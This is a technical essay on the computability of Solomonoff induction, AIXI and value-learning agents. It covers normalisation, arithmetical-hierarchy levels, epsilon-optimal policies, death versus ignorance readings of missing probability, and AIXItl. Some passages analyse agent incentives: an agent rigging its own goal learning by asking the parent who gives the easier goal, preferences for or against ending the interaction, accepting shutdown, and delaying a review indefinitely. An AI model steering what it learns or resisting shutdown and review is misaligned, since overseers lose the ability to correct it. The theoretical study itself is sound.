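The plain prior still counts the silent 5-bit program, because that program printed the history, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 12/13. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that such probabilities expose an agent to a sure loss. If the agent treats its probabilities as fair prices for bets that pay 1, it would sell a bet on 0 for 8/13 and a bet on 1 for 4/13. When either 0 or 1 is certain to come next, the agent collects 12/13 and pays out 1.

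The leak can also distort an agent's exploration. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that seeks uncertain outcomes to learn from them. One action would reveal which of two environments the agent is in, but it produces a percept only 10% of the time. The other action produces a percept half the time, and that percept is the same in both environments. With leaky probabilities, the agent scores the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second, which teaches it nothing. After normalisation, the scores are 1 and 0.

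Solomonoff's normalisation divides the weight for each possible next symbol by the total weight for all next symbols. In the full prior it does this at every step from the start of the string:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

where *a* is 0 or 1, and the empty string has probability 1. This never lowers a string's probability, so the normalised prior keeps *M*'s guarantee of good prediction.

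Normalising *M* raises the level of a string's probability from Sigma-1 (approximable from below) to Delta-2. Suppose the normalised prior were still approximable from below. If the rising estimates had reached 0.66 for 0 and 0.33 for 1, the probability of 0 would have to lie between 0.66 and 0.67, because the true values add up to one. Further computing would narrow this range arbitrarily far, so the normalised prior would be computable, which the diagonal argument rules out. *M* can be Sigma-1 only because its probabilities can add up to less than one. The difference doesn't matter for prediction, since the predictions of both versions are Delta-2.

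Removing every program with finite output makes the prediction much harder to compute. In the table, the 2-bit program loses its influence on the next symbol because it will stop printing 99 symbols later. The prediction therefore depends on whether each program will keep printing forever. For a string's probability to stay above some value *q*, for every *n* there must exist a time by which programs with a total weight above *q* have printed *n* more symbols. This "for all, there exists" pattern is typical of Pi-2.

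Leike and Hutter prove that this prior is not even limit computable for a reference machine they designed for the purpose. For each number *n*, the machine has a program that prints a label for *n*, then runs the *n*th program on each input in turn and prints a symbol each time it halts. The output is endless only if the *n*th program halts on every input. An algorithm that converged to this prior would therefore also converge to the correct answer about whether the *n*th program halts on every input, a Pi-2 question that no algorithm can answer in the limit. Leike and Hutter expect the same result for every reference machine but have not proved it.

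Normalisation is the better fix for an agent that needs ordinary probabilities, because it removes the probability leak and, unlike the endless-output version, keeps the predictions limit computable.

### Whether a universal predictor exists

Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can both learn every computable pattern and be computable. *M* meets the first requirement and nearly meets the second. Sterkenburg considers relaxing the second to accept every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method. A universal method would then have to do as well as all of these while being limit computable itself. But the diagonal argument, with a halting oracle to run the predictor, rules this out too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

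Sterkenburg argues that if we give up on running *M* and value it only for learning every computable pattern, a simpler definition is enough. A weighted average of all computable probability measures learns the same patterns and has no leak. The point of including leaky environments was to stay close to computability, so it makes little sense to keep them after abandoning that aim.

The main defence of *M* is Leike and Hutter's view that an ideal only has to be limit computable. Solomonoff compares approximating *M* to finding the shortest route through many cities. We never know how much longer our best route is than the shortest one, but we use it anyway. He adds that we always know which of two approximations to *M* is better.

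Each newly found program raises a lower bound on *M*, so the estimates of *M* itself keep improving. The predictions can still get worse, as the move from 2/3 to 8/13 and back shows. Neth makes the same point about limit-computable quantities in general. The traveller's case is different because a shorter route is always better.

For practical use, Solomonoff recommends estimating a predictor's future errors by testing it on held-out data. This is sensible, but the test works equally well for predictors unrelated to *M*. The fact that a predictor approximates *M* also gives little reason to prefer it. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to *M* if we choose a suitable reference machine and suitable limits on the computation.

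Neth also finds a problem with combining two common defences of *M*. When critics object that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that different choices almost surely lead to the same predictions in the long run. They answer the objection that *M* is incomputable by saying we can use approximations, but approximations need not agree in the long run. For example, suppose one predictor always assigns 0 a probability of 1/2, and another divides its initial probability equally between a fair coin and an endless run of 0s. After ten 0s, the second assigns a probability of about 0.9995 to another 0, while the first still assigns 1/2.

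The defence therefore supports the claim that a computer can approach *M* on any single question, but it doesn't make any predictor we can run universal. A value learner with computable beliefs will never learn some patterns, and its designer partly determines which ones by choosing the approximation. How much this matters depends on where the data comes from. Natural data isn't chosen to defeat a particular predictor, though Laplace's rule shows that a sequence that does so can be very ordinary. An opponent with a copy of the predictor's program can produce such a sequence on purpose.

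## Why the best action cannot be computed

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows that AIXI's actions are incomputable and explains why, for AIXI, choosing is harder than predicting. The incomputability of AIXI's predictions is not enough to prove this, because choosing an action can be easier than predicting what will happen. If action A yields more reward than action B under every program that fits the history, an agent can choose A over B without knowing how probable any of those programs is.

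The agent can run forever. A discount function keeps its total reward finite by giving each future cycle a weight, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is the expected weighted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

### An environment that rewards only deviation

Suppose some program could compute AIXI's policy. We could then write an environment that runs this program as a subroutine. In each cycle, the environment calculates what AIXI would do and compares it with what the agent did. The reward is 0 until the first mismatch and 1 in every cycle after it.

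This environment is computable, because it needs nothing beyond the program we assumed. The universal mixture therefore gives it a positive weight, say 1/1024. When AIXI acts in this environment, its actions always match the program's output, so every reward is 0.

Hutter had already proved that the value AIXI expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true value. Here the true value is 0, so at some point AIXI expects less than 1/1024 from carrying on. Since its policy is optimal under its beliefs, no other policy can have a higher expected value at that point.

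But deviating does have a higher expected value. The environment predicted every 0 with certainty, so no percept has lowered its probability, and AIXI still gives it a probability of at least 1/1024. If it is the true environment, a single deviation brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle, for a value of 1. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at least 1/1024. This contradicts the previous step, so no program can compute AIXI's policy.

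The result holds for every reference machine, because a different machine would give the environment another positive weight and the argument would still work. It also covers a program that takes a finite lifetime as input, because we can pick a lifetime long enough for the expected value to fall below the environment's weight.

However, the contradiction appears only after a long run of zero rewards. Leike shows that, for any computable policy, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it keeps the expected reward above some threshold. Such a machine makes AIXI almost certain that any deviation leads to zero reward forever. A simple program can then reproduce AIXI's behaviour until the expected reward falls too low. The theorem therefore rules out only a program that chooses the best action after every possible history.

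### Exact ties

Planning alone does not make the problem harder than prediction. To value an action, the agent adds up the possible future rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the history that leads to it. If rewards are never negative, this total never falls as the computer finds more programs. Dividing it by the probability of the history so far can make the result rise or fall, as it does for predictions, so the values are also limit computable.

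The extra difficulty comes from picking the highest value. Suppose that A and B both have a value of exactly 0.5, and that the computer's estimates approach 0.5 in turn:

| Update | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Take the current leader | Switch only for a lead above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | A | A |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | B | B |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.45 | A | A |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.4875 | B | B |
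| 5 | 0.49375 | 0.4875 | A | B |
| 6 | 0.49375 | 0.496875 | B | B |

If the pattern continues, the leading action changes at every update, and the fourth column never stops changing. The agent would do equally well with either action, but the computation still has to output one of them. A rule such as "take A in a tie" doesn't help, because no finite number of updates can establish that the tie is exact.

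Even with a halting oracle, a computer could not always determine the best action. It could calculate each action's value to any requested accuracy. If two values were 0.50 and 0.51, it would eventually detect the difference and stop, but if they were equal, it would keep refining them forever. Leike and Hutter therefore place exactly optimal AIXI in Delta-3, one level above its values.

They also construct an environment in which breaking ties correctly means answering a Pi-2 question. The observations first specify a number *n*. After that, action B pays 1 in every cycle. The result of action A depends on a number *i* that the environment draws at random, with probability 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2 and so on. If the *n*th program halts on input *i*, A also pays 1 in every cycle. Otherwise the environment produces nothing more. A is therefore as good as B if the *n*th program halts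 on every input, and worse if the program fails to halt on even one. An agent that prefers A in ties takes A exactly when the program halts on every input, which no algorithm can determine in the limit.

This agent knows which environment it is in. AIXI doesn't, and Leike and Hutter do not show that it ever faces such a tie.

### Accepting a nearly optimal action

The last column of the table shows how to avoid the problem. If the agent switches only when the other action leads by more than a margin of 0.01, it switches three times and then stays with B. This rule works in general because, once all the estimates are close to the true values, every switch must raise the true value of the chosen action by some minimum amount. Values cannot exceed 1, so the switching stops. The final choice may fall short of the best one by slightly more than the margin, but the designer can make the margin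 as small as they like. Leike and Hutter round the values to a grid in their proof, which has the same effect.

Small losses can add up over a long life, so the margin has to shrink as the agent ages. Halving it every cycle is enough to keep the total loss below a fixed epsilon. Leike and Hutter add that epsilon may also shrink to zero over time, at any computable rate.

An epsilon-optimal agent can thus be Delta-2, the same level as its values. It doesn't have to answer the Pi-2 question of whether two actions are exactly tied. If the *n*th program halts on every input except 20, A's value is lower than B's by less than one in a million, and the agent may take either.

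### Futures that end

The definition of value in Hutter's 2005 book creates a different obstacle. The universal mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, so some possible futures end. Leike and Hutter call the book's definition the iterative value, *W*, and compare it with a recursive value, *V*:

$$W=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t\ldots e_m}\nu(e_t\ldots e_m)\,[\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m]$$

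$$V=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\;\sum_{e_t\ldots e_k}\nu(e_t\ldots e_k)\,\gamma_k r_k$$

Here ν(*e*ₜ…*e*ₘ) is the probability of the percepts from now until cycle *m*, given the history and the agent's actions. The discount weight of cycle *k* is γₖ, and Γ is the total weight of all remaining cycles. *W* multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the future lasts until *m*, then takes the limit as *m* goes to infinity. *V* multiplies each reward by the probability that the future lasts until that reward arrives.

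The two definitions can disagree about which action is best. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, followed by zeros forever. Under *V*, the first action is worth a hundred times as much as the second, but under *W* it is worth nothing because the environment ends before cycle 2. The iterative agent therefore chooses the second action and does not maximise expected reward.

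*W* is also harder to compute than *V*, which counts a reward once it arrives, whatever happens later. If a program gives high rewards for a million cycles and then freezes, *W* counts none of those rewards, so the agent has to know whether the program will keep printing forever. This raises the level by one, as it did for the version of Solomonoff's prior that keeps only endless output.

Leike and Hutter explain the original choice as a natural adaptation of the search methods used for games like chess. With a finite lifetime, this choice does little harm to computability. The formula still ignores futures that end too early, but a program only has to reach cycle *m*, which a computer can confirm by running it.

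The recursive value still gives an agent a reason to avoid ending the interaction. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes an environment with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe has a value of 1. Always taking the risk has a value of only 2/3, because the agent loses the rewards it would have received later.

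This depends on the rewards being nonnegative. An ending brings no further reward, so an agent that expects to lose 1 in every cycle prefers an ending to continuing. Adding 1 to all rewards would remove this preference, but the same change would make no difference in an environment that never ends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also shows that with negative rewards, the recursive value may no longer be approximable from below. A designer who replaces rewards with utilities therefore has to decide what utility to assign to an ending.

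### The levels, and the cost of universality

The table combines the results from both Leike and Hutter papers. "Sigma-1-hard" means that anyone who had the policy could use it to answer every Sigma-1 question, including the halting problem. "Pi-2-hard" means the same for Pi-2 questions.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Delta-2 | Delta-1 (computable) |
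| AIXI, recursive value | Delta-3, Sigma-1-hard | Delta-2, Sigma-1-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | Delta-3, Sigma-1-hard | Delta-2, Sigma-1-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite lifetime | Delta-4, Pi-2-hard | Delta-3, Pi-2-hard |

The Delta levels are upper bounds that hold for every reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove the hardness results only for machines they chose for the purpose.

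The first row shows that planning over an endless future can be computable. The environment in this row is an ordinary probability measure, so its percept probabilities add up to one, and a computer can calculate them to any accuracy. Discounting then lets the agent ignore the distant future. With weights that halve every cycle and an epsilon of 0.01, the agent only has to look eight cycles ahead. If there are two actions and two possible percepts in each cycle, that means checking 65,536 futures.

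If the weights fall by only 1% per cycle, the agent has to look 528 cycles ahead and consider more than 10^317 futures. The calculation is infeasible in practice, but it would eventually finish.

Even in a known world, ties between actions make the exactly optimal action hard to compute. Leike and Hutter cite earlier work showing that planning can be undecidable in environments with hidden states. The first two rows of the table show that universality adds one more level in each column.

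Learning isn't what costs the extra level. Suppose a designer gives the agent a finite list of computable environments with known weights, none of which can end. Their weighted average is computable too, so the agent can learn which environment it is in and still have a computable near-optimal policy. We can still write a program that rewards only deviation from this policy, but it is either missing from the list or has too little weight to affect a near-optimal choice. AIXI has no such way out, because its mixture has to include every computable environment. (The mixture does not include AIXI itself.)

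Leike and Hutter looked for an ideal agent that is limit computable, and the epsilon-optimal recursive AIXI qualifies. But it may explore too little to discover the best policy, so they also modify Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which follows AIXI's policy but switches to a period of exploration whenever it expects to gain enough information about its environment. The modified agent uses near-optimal policies instead of optimal ones, which makes it limit computable. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero.

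This guarantee has a safety weakness because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. Once the agent is in an inescapable trap, all actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. Leike points out that an agent with such a guarantee even has to explore the traps, since they might contain large rewards.

### Solving the halting problem with a near-optimal policy

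An epsilon-optimal AIXI can still be incomputable. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing a universal mixture under which every near-optimal policy solves the halting problem.

The construction adds a special environment ν to an ordinary universal mixture ξ. This environment behaves exactly like ξ until the agent has observed *n* − 1 ones followed by a zero, which encodes *n*. From then on, action A gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Action B gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the *n*th program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. A computer can approximate ν from below by running the *n*th program and adding B's rewards if it halts.

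The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{1}{8}\,\xi.$$

The mixture is still universal because it gives positive weight to everything in ξ. Its two parts, ν and ξ, assign the same probability to the observations that encode *n*, so these observations do not change the ratio of the parts' weights. After these observations, the agent knows what ν contributes to the value of each action in each case. The contribution of ξ is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1/8.

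| Does the *n*th program halt? | Lowest possible value of the better action | Highest possible value of the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | B: 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 1/2 | A: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1 = 3/8 |
| No | A: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 0 = 1/4 | B: 1/2 × 0 + 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 |

The gap is at least 1/8 in both cases. (Dividing by the total weight, 5/8, would widen it to 1/5.) Let epsilon be 1/9. The worse action's value is then lower than the better one's by more than epsilon, so every epsilon-optimal policy takes B if the *n*th program halts and A if it doesn't. We could find out whether a program halts by giving the policy a history that encodes the program's number and looking at the action. A program that computed such a policy would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

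This proof needs a reference machine that gives ν a large weight. On a more ordinary machine the weight might be 2^−200, and an agent with an epsilon of 1/9 could ignore ν.

The proof that works for every machine doesn't close this gap, because it shows only that deviating gains at least the weight of the environment that rewards it, and this weight may also be smaller than epsilon. But the proof does apply if epsilon shrinks to zero over time, because epsilon eventually falls below any fixed weight. An agent whose choices become arbitrarily close to optimal is therefore incomputable on every machine. For a fixed epsilon such as 0.01, these two proofs leave the question open.

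### Open questions about AIXI's level

AIXI's exact level is also uncertain, since the exactly optimal recursive version might still be limit computable. In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Leike and Hutter claim that AIXI "is not limit computable", but they prove this only for the iterative value with an infinite lifetime and a specially chosen machine. It is also unclear whether AIXI is complete for any level, meaning that it belongs to the level and is as hard as anything in it. The exact level of the epsilon-optimal version is also unknown.

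How hard the best action is to compute depends partly on how often ties occur. Leike and Hutter ask whether there is a universal mixture under which the iterative AIXI faces only finitely many ties. If so, a program could store the right action for each tie in a finite table and compare values everywhere else, which would lower the upper bound. If some mixture produces infinitely many ties, the lower bound might rise.

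A later paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, proves that the recursive value at the start of the agent's life is approximable from below if rewards are nonnegative and can be zero. This is stronger than limit computability, but Wyeth and Hutter note that it "does not directly improve" the result for epsilon-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability.

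Another problem is that Leike and Hutter's extension of the arithmetic hierarchy to real-valued quantities does not quite match the usual notion of approximability from above. Wyeth and Hutter have since written an introduction to computability and its higher levels for real-valued functions, which Wyeth presents in *the arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* as groundwork for studying AIXI. The exact levels of AIXI and its epsilon-optimal version still appear to be open.

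## What uncertainty about values adds to the problem

AIXI is uncertain only about the world. A value learner is also uncertain about which utility function is right, and this could be a second source of incomputability. The learner acts exactly as if it had one fixed utility function, the inner sum $\bar U(h)$ in Dewey's formula. This function averages the scores that the utility functions in the pool give a complete history *h*, weighting each by its probability given *h*. The difficulty added by uncertainty about values therefore depends on how hard $\bar U$ is to compute.

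*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states the same equivalence for any agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor goal yields 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the blended utility is 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. The child asks the mother, and would still do so if asking her reduced utility by 1 under both goals, since 9 is more than 1.

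Anyone can compute this blend, so being able to compute it does not guarantee sensible learning. Armstrong and colleagues add that we cannot tell from the blended function alone whether an agent can steer what it learns. We need to look at the learning rule to find out.

### Finite pools

Suppose a value learner considers finitely many computable utility functions with scores between 0 and 1, and a program can compute each function's probability given any history. A program can then also compute the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities. Replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with this average does not raise any of Leike and Hutter's upper bounds on incomputability for finite lifetimes. A near-optimal version of this value learner is limit computable, like near-optimal AIXI, and it is computable if the environment is known and computable.

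Even an infinite pool of functions can be harmless. If a program can list the functions and their prior weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the functions after the twentieth have a total weight below one in a million. The program can start with the first twenty and add more if the evidence makes those improbable.

The assumption that a program can compute the probabilities does not always hold. When there are finitely many possible observations, updating on one of them means dividing one probability by another. For continuous quantities, the updated probabilities can be uncomputable. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct two computable random numbers between 0 and 1 such that anyone who could compute the probabilities for the first, given the second, could solve the halting problem. A value learner that used a person's reaction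 time, to infinitely many decimal places, as evidence could run into this problem. AIXI doesn't, because its percepts come from a finite set. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that adding independent noise to the measurement makes the probabilities computable again, provided the noise is computable and its distribution is smooth enough.

### Goals that a computer can only approach

Some goals have no computable utility function. Suppose someone wants a program that eventually stops, and the agent has to approve or decline a given program. The utility is 1 for approving a program that stops, 0 for approving one that runs forever, and 1/2 for declining. A computer can approximate this function from below by starting the utility of approval at 0 and raising it to 1 if the program stops.

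With this goal, even a near-optimal agent in a fully known world is incomputable. If coin tosses choose which program the agent is shown, a policy that always comes within 1/4 of the best achievable utility must approve exactly those programs that halt, so it solves the halting problem. The incomputability comes entirely from the goal, because the environment is computable and the pool contains only one utility function. A designer could avoid it by asking for a program that halts within a year.

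A program can list all utility functions that can be approximated from below. It treats every possible program as a source of estimates, starts each utility at 0, and ignores any estimate that would lower the utility or raise it above 1. Every program then defines such a function, including programs that never output anything.

To update such a pool by Bayes' rule, let *w*ᵢ be the prior weight of the utility function *U*ᵢ, and let *L*ᵢ(*h*) be the probability of the percepts in *h* if *U*ᵢ is right and the agent takes the actions in *h*. The blend is

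$$\bar U(h)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,L_i(h)\,U_i(h)}{\sum_i w_i\,L_i(h)}.$$

If the weights, probabilities and scores can be approximated from below, so can the numerator and the denominator. Their ratio is then limit computable, like AIXI's predictions. The estimated ratio falls when the computer finds more weight for a function that has so far scored *h* at 0, and rises again if that function's score later increases.

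Leike and Hutter prove their theorems for rewards and do not state the following extension to value learners, which is inferred from their lemmas. If the agent's lifetime and its sets of actions and percepts are finite, there are finitely many complete histories. For each history, its probability under the universal mixture and its blended utility are both limit computable, and so is their product. To value an action, the agent takes finitely many sums and maxima of these products and divides by the probability of the history so far. Each of these operations preserves limit computability, because applying it to the estimates gives results that converge to the result for the true values.

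Leike and Hutter also show that if the values are limit computable, so is some epsilon-optimal policy. A value learner with this pool and a finite lifetime therefore has a near-optimal policy at the same level of computability as near-optimal AIXI, provided that at least one function in the pool gives the evidence a positive probability.

The pool still lacks some natural goals, such as wanting a program that never crashes. The score for approving a program starts at 1 and drops to 0 if the program crashes, so it can be approximated from above but generally not from below. A designer can add such functions without losing limit computability, as long as a program can list them and produce converging estimates between 0 and 1 for each. The blend still converges because the prior weights add up to at most one, which limits the effect of functions far down the list.

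### Learning that the agent cannot influence

At the start of AIXI's life, its expected reward can be approximated from below if rewards are nonnegative. A value learner's expected utility may be only limit computable even then, because computing its blend of utility functions requires dividing by the weight of the evidence, so estimates of the blend can fall as they are refined.

This cost can disappear if the learning process is "uninfluenceable", as Armstrong and colleagues call it. The environment alone then determines how probable each utility function is, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. For example, if the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either one simply reveals the answer. Let *P*(*U* | ν) be the probability that *U* is right in environment ν. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of *U* given *h* has the mixture's probability ξ(*h*)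 in its denominator. When the agent calculates the expected utility of a plan, it multiplies by ξ(*h*) again, and the two cancel:

$$\sum_h \xi(h)\,\bar U(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_U P(U\mid\nu)\sum_h \nu(h)\,U(h).$$

If *P*(*U* | ν) and the scores can be approximated from below, so can the whole right-hand side. The condition that stops the agent from steering what it learns therefore also makes its initial expected utility easier to approximate.

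Once the agent has a history, it has to divide by that history's probability, as AIXI does, but this doesn't change how it ranks its actions.

### A pool that no program can list

No program can list exactly the total computable utility functions, meaning those for which some program computes a score for every history. A cautious designer might want this pool because it would exclude the goal of approving programs that stop. But given any program that lists only such functions, we can build a function that disagrees with the *n*th function on the list about the *n*th history. This new function is total and computable, yet missing from the list. No program can list exactly the programs that print forever, for the same reason.

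Assigning a weight of zero to the unwanted programs doesn't help. An algorithm whose estimates converged to the right weights would also converge to the right answer on whether any given program halts on every input. That is a Pi-2 question, and no algorithm can answer all such questions in the limit. The mixture may not be any easier to compute than the individual weights. Leike and Hutter's version of Solomonoff's prior that counts only programs with infinite output is also a mixture, and it is not limit computable on some reference machines.

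The obstacle arises only when the same utility function has to score histories of every length, so it disappears if the designer fixes the lifetime in advance. With a lifetime of 100 cycles, there are finitely many complete histories, so a utility function is a finite table. A program can list all tables whose entries are fractions, which approximate any other table as closely as we like. It can also run any candidate program on every history in the table and confirm once the candidate has returned every score.

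If the agent has no fixed lifetime, the designer can use a smaller pool that a program can list, such as the primitive-recursive functions, and accept that some computable goals are missing. The alternative is to include programs that may never return an answer, which leads back to the pool of functions approximable from below. If a utility program in that pool never returns a score for a history, the history's score under that program is 0, the lowest possible.

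### Death or ignorance

A similar question is how an agent with general utilities should count the missing probability when environments stop producing percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) compares two answers for a version of AIXI that can maximise any continuous, nonnegative utility over histories.

The first treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Each finite history then has some probability of being the agent's whole life, so the designer has to assign it a utility too. The idea comes from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which proves that for a reward-maximising agent, missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering an inescapable state where every reward is 0.

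Adding a constant to every reward can change whether the agent prefers to continue, and a value learner has this problem with every utility function in its pool. Two functions may rank all endless histories in the same order, yet one may score an early end as good and the other as bad.

Reading the missing probability as a chance of death also gives a poor estimate of danger. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle tends to zero along its actual history, whatever the true risk, because the agent learns only from cycles it has survived. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about their paper, Wyeth calls the interpretation insufficiently justified.

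The second answer treats the missing probability as ignorance. When a program stops producing percepts, the agent loses that program's prediction, but the world may well continue. The agent considers every ordinary probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. These distributions can divide the missing probability among the possible continuations in any way.

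To get a single number from all these distributions, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to a future with utility 1 and 0.3 to a future with utility 0.4. The other 0.2 is missing, and the lowest utility that any future can have is 0.1. The integral goes through the utility levels from the bottom up and asks how much probability guarantees at least that level:

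- From 0 to 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 1, because every future has at least this utility.
- From 0.1 to 0.4, it is 0.8.
- From 0.4 to 1, it is 0.5.

Multiplying each probability by the width of its range gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.64. Assigning the missing 0.2 to the worst possible future gives the same result, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.64. The Choquet integral is therefore the lowest expected utility under any of the distributions. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

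### The perilous environment

The choice of reading can reverse the agent's decision in the environment with a safe action that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 2 or ends the interaction, which Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1. An agent that always takes the risk gets the first reward with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. On the death reading, this policy is worth

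$$2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+2\cdot\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\dots=\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac23.$$

On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst about what happens after the percepts stop. No reward in this environment is below 1, so the worst case is a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. The percepts stop in cycle 1 with probability 1/2, when the remaining discount weights add up to 1. They stop in cycle 2 with probability 1/4, when the remaining weights add up to 1/2, and so on. These rewards add 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, which brings it to 4/3, more than the value of the safe policy.

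The last two columns of the table show the values after subtracting 1 from every reward.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, rewards lowered by 1 | Risky, rewards lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, original rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, original rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Solomonoff's normalisation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

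Lowering all rewards by 1 changes the agent's choice from safe to risky on the death reading. It never changes the choice on the ignorance reading, because the worst case falls by the same amount. A weakness of the ignorance reading is that the agent switches from risky to safe if the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, even though no action in this environment ever gives a reward of 0. Normalisation ignores the endings, so it always favours the risky action here.

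### When values can be approximated from below

Wyeth and Hutter show that the best achievable value at the start of the agent's life is approximable from below under three conditions. The utility function must be nonnegative, continuous and approximable from below, the environment must be approximable from below, and the agent must assign missing probability the utility of the worst possible continuation, as the Choquet integral does.

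The last condition matters because the missing probability shrinks as the computer runs programs for longer. When a program that has printed nothing for a long time prints another percept, its weight moves from the missing probability to a particular continuation. If the agent had already assumed the worst continuation, this move can only raise the estimate.

On the death reading, the agent's value estimates no longer rise steadily towards the true value if rewards can be negative. Suppose a program with weight 1/4 fits the history but has not yet printed the next percept, so the agent counts future reward under that program as 0. If the program then prints a reward of −1, the estimate falls by 1/4 (before discounting). If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the death and ignorance readings give the same value, and the problem does not arise.

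A designer may also want the agent to accept being shut down. That requires giving some shortened histories a higher utility than their worst continuations, which the third condition rules out. If the agent's lifetime is finite and the scores are computable, the values are still limit computable, because the probability that a history ends at a given point is the difference between two quantities that can be approximated from below.

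A mixture over a finite class of computable functions can meet these conditions, but a mixture over the class of functions approximable from below generally can't, because its estimates may fall. Uninfluenceable learning avoids this problem by removing the division that causes it.

### Goals without a best policy

Requiring continuity excludes goals that have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter's example works like the button in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, which gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t* if the agent first presses it in cycle *t*. An endless history in which the agent never presses the button has a utility of 0, but histories that match it for the first million cycles can have a utility close to 1.

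No program can compute this function for endless histories, because after any finite number of cycles without a press, the agent might still press the button later. But a program can approximate it from below by keeping the score at 0 until the agent presses the button, then raising it to 1 − 1/*t*. The pool of all functions that can be approximated from below therefore includes goals that have no best policy if the agent can live forever.

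A value learner can face the same problem even if every function in its pool is continuous. Suppose function A gives the agent 1/2 for working in the first cycle, 1/4 for working in the second, and so on, while function B gives every history 0. The agent may call a review at any time, but it can't work afterward. The evidence rule gives A probability 1 if a review ever takes place and B probability 1 if none does. Calling the review after *n* cycles of work has a blended utility of 1 − 2^−*n*, and never calling it has a blended utility of 0. The agent always gains by working one more cycle before calling the review.

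Discounting can't fix this, because A already discounts later work. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.001 can call the review after ten cycles. A deadline for the review would also help. The evidence rule would then depend on only finitely many cycles, so the blend would be continuous and a best policy would exist.

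## Approximation by searching short programs under a time limit

Running something like AIXI requires limiting the search. The obvious way is to keep AIXI's formula but average only over environments that a program of at most *l* bits can compute within *t* steps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter finds this useless in practice because the agent still plans by trying every sequence of actions and percepts. In chess, such an agent would play at least as well as any brute-force player with time *t*, but brute-force players with a reasonable amount of time play very poorly. Hutter's AIXI*tl* instead searches over whole agents, which may plan by any method that fits the limits.

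### How AIXI*tl* chooses

Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and a claim, which is a number for the reward it will collect from now on. If AIXI*tl* simply followed the highest claim, a program that always claimed a million would win. It therefore admits a program only with a proof that, after any history, its claim is no higher than its value, meaning the expected reward under the universal mixture of following that program from then on. The procedure is:

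1. List every string of *l*<sub>P</sub> bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard the programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs on the history for at most *t* steps each. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
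4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

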